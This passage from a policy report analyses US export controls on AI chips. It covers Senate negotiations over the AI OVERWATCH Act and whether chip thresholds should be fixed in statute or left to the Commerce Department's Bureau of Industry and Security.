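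Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The committee questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang the same day about the smuggling of the company's chips into China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed and says congressional leaders expected to release the defence package within days.

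None of the bills had become law by December 5, 2026, and the final parameters could differ from those in the April text. Faisal describes a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips, whereas the April version of the Senate bill sets no end date for its ban on restricted chips. The negotiated package also addresses remote access to chips in overseas data centres. The immediate effect on H200 sales might be small, because NVIDIA had already stopped selling the chip under licence.

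### Thresholds in law or agency discretion

Lawfare describes the dispute over the AI OVERWATCH Act as partly a struggle between Congress and the president over who controls export policy. Supporters of statutory thresholds can point to the H20, whose legal status changed twice in 2025 while its hardware stayed the same. A statute would make it harder for a president to trade chip licences for concessions on other matters. It would also give designers and investors a public limit to plan around for several years.

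The main argument for discretion is that BIS can revise the parameters faster than Congress can. BIS dropped the interconnect condition about a year after introducing it, after NVIDIA had shown how easily a designer could avoid it. If Congress had written the 2022 test into law and prevented BIS from adding to it, China could have kept buying H800s until Congress passed an amendment.

The Senate bill would bar BIS from changing the bill's technical parameters until 24 months after the strategy goes to Congress. At the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the typical data-centre chip's 16-bit speed would rise about 2.6-fold over those 24 months, and its memory bandwidth about 1.5-fold. After that, BIS could change the parameters only if the change did not harm national security, a majority of an interagency committee approved it, and the Commerce Department consulted Congress at least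 30 days in advance.

On a plain reading, the freeze mostly restricts BIS's power to loosen the controls. BIS could not exempt a chip that met one of the numerical limits in the statute. But the bill also covers any chip classified under 3A090, without fixing the contents of that entry at a particular date, so BIS could bring more chips under the licence requirement at any time by adding a parameter to 3A090.

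That asymmetry makes sense given events since 2022. Being able to act quickly helped BIS close loopholes, while the reversals over the H20 came from decisions to relax a control in exchange for something else. The drawback is that an outdated limit could remain in force for years after it began to cover harmless products. The Senate bill reduces this risk by excluding general-purpose CPUs and chips not designed or marketed for data centres. But the second exclusion is the same marketing test that Ning and Wentzlaff want to replace, and under the bill, BIS could not replace it with an architectural test on its own if that reduced the number of chips covered.
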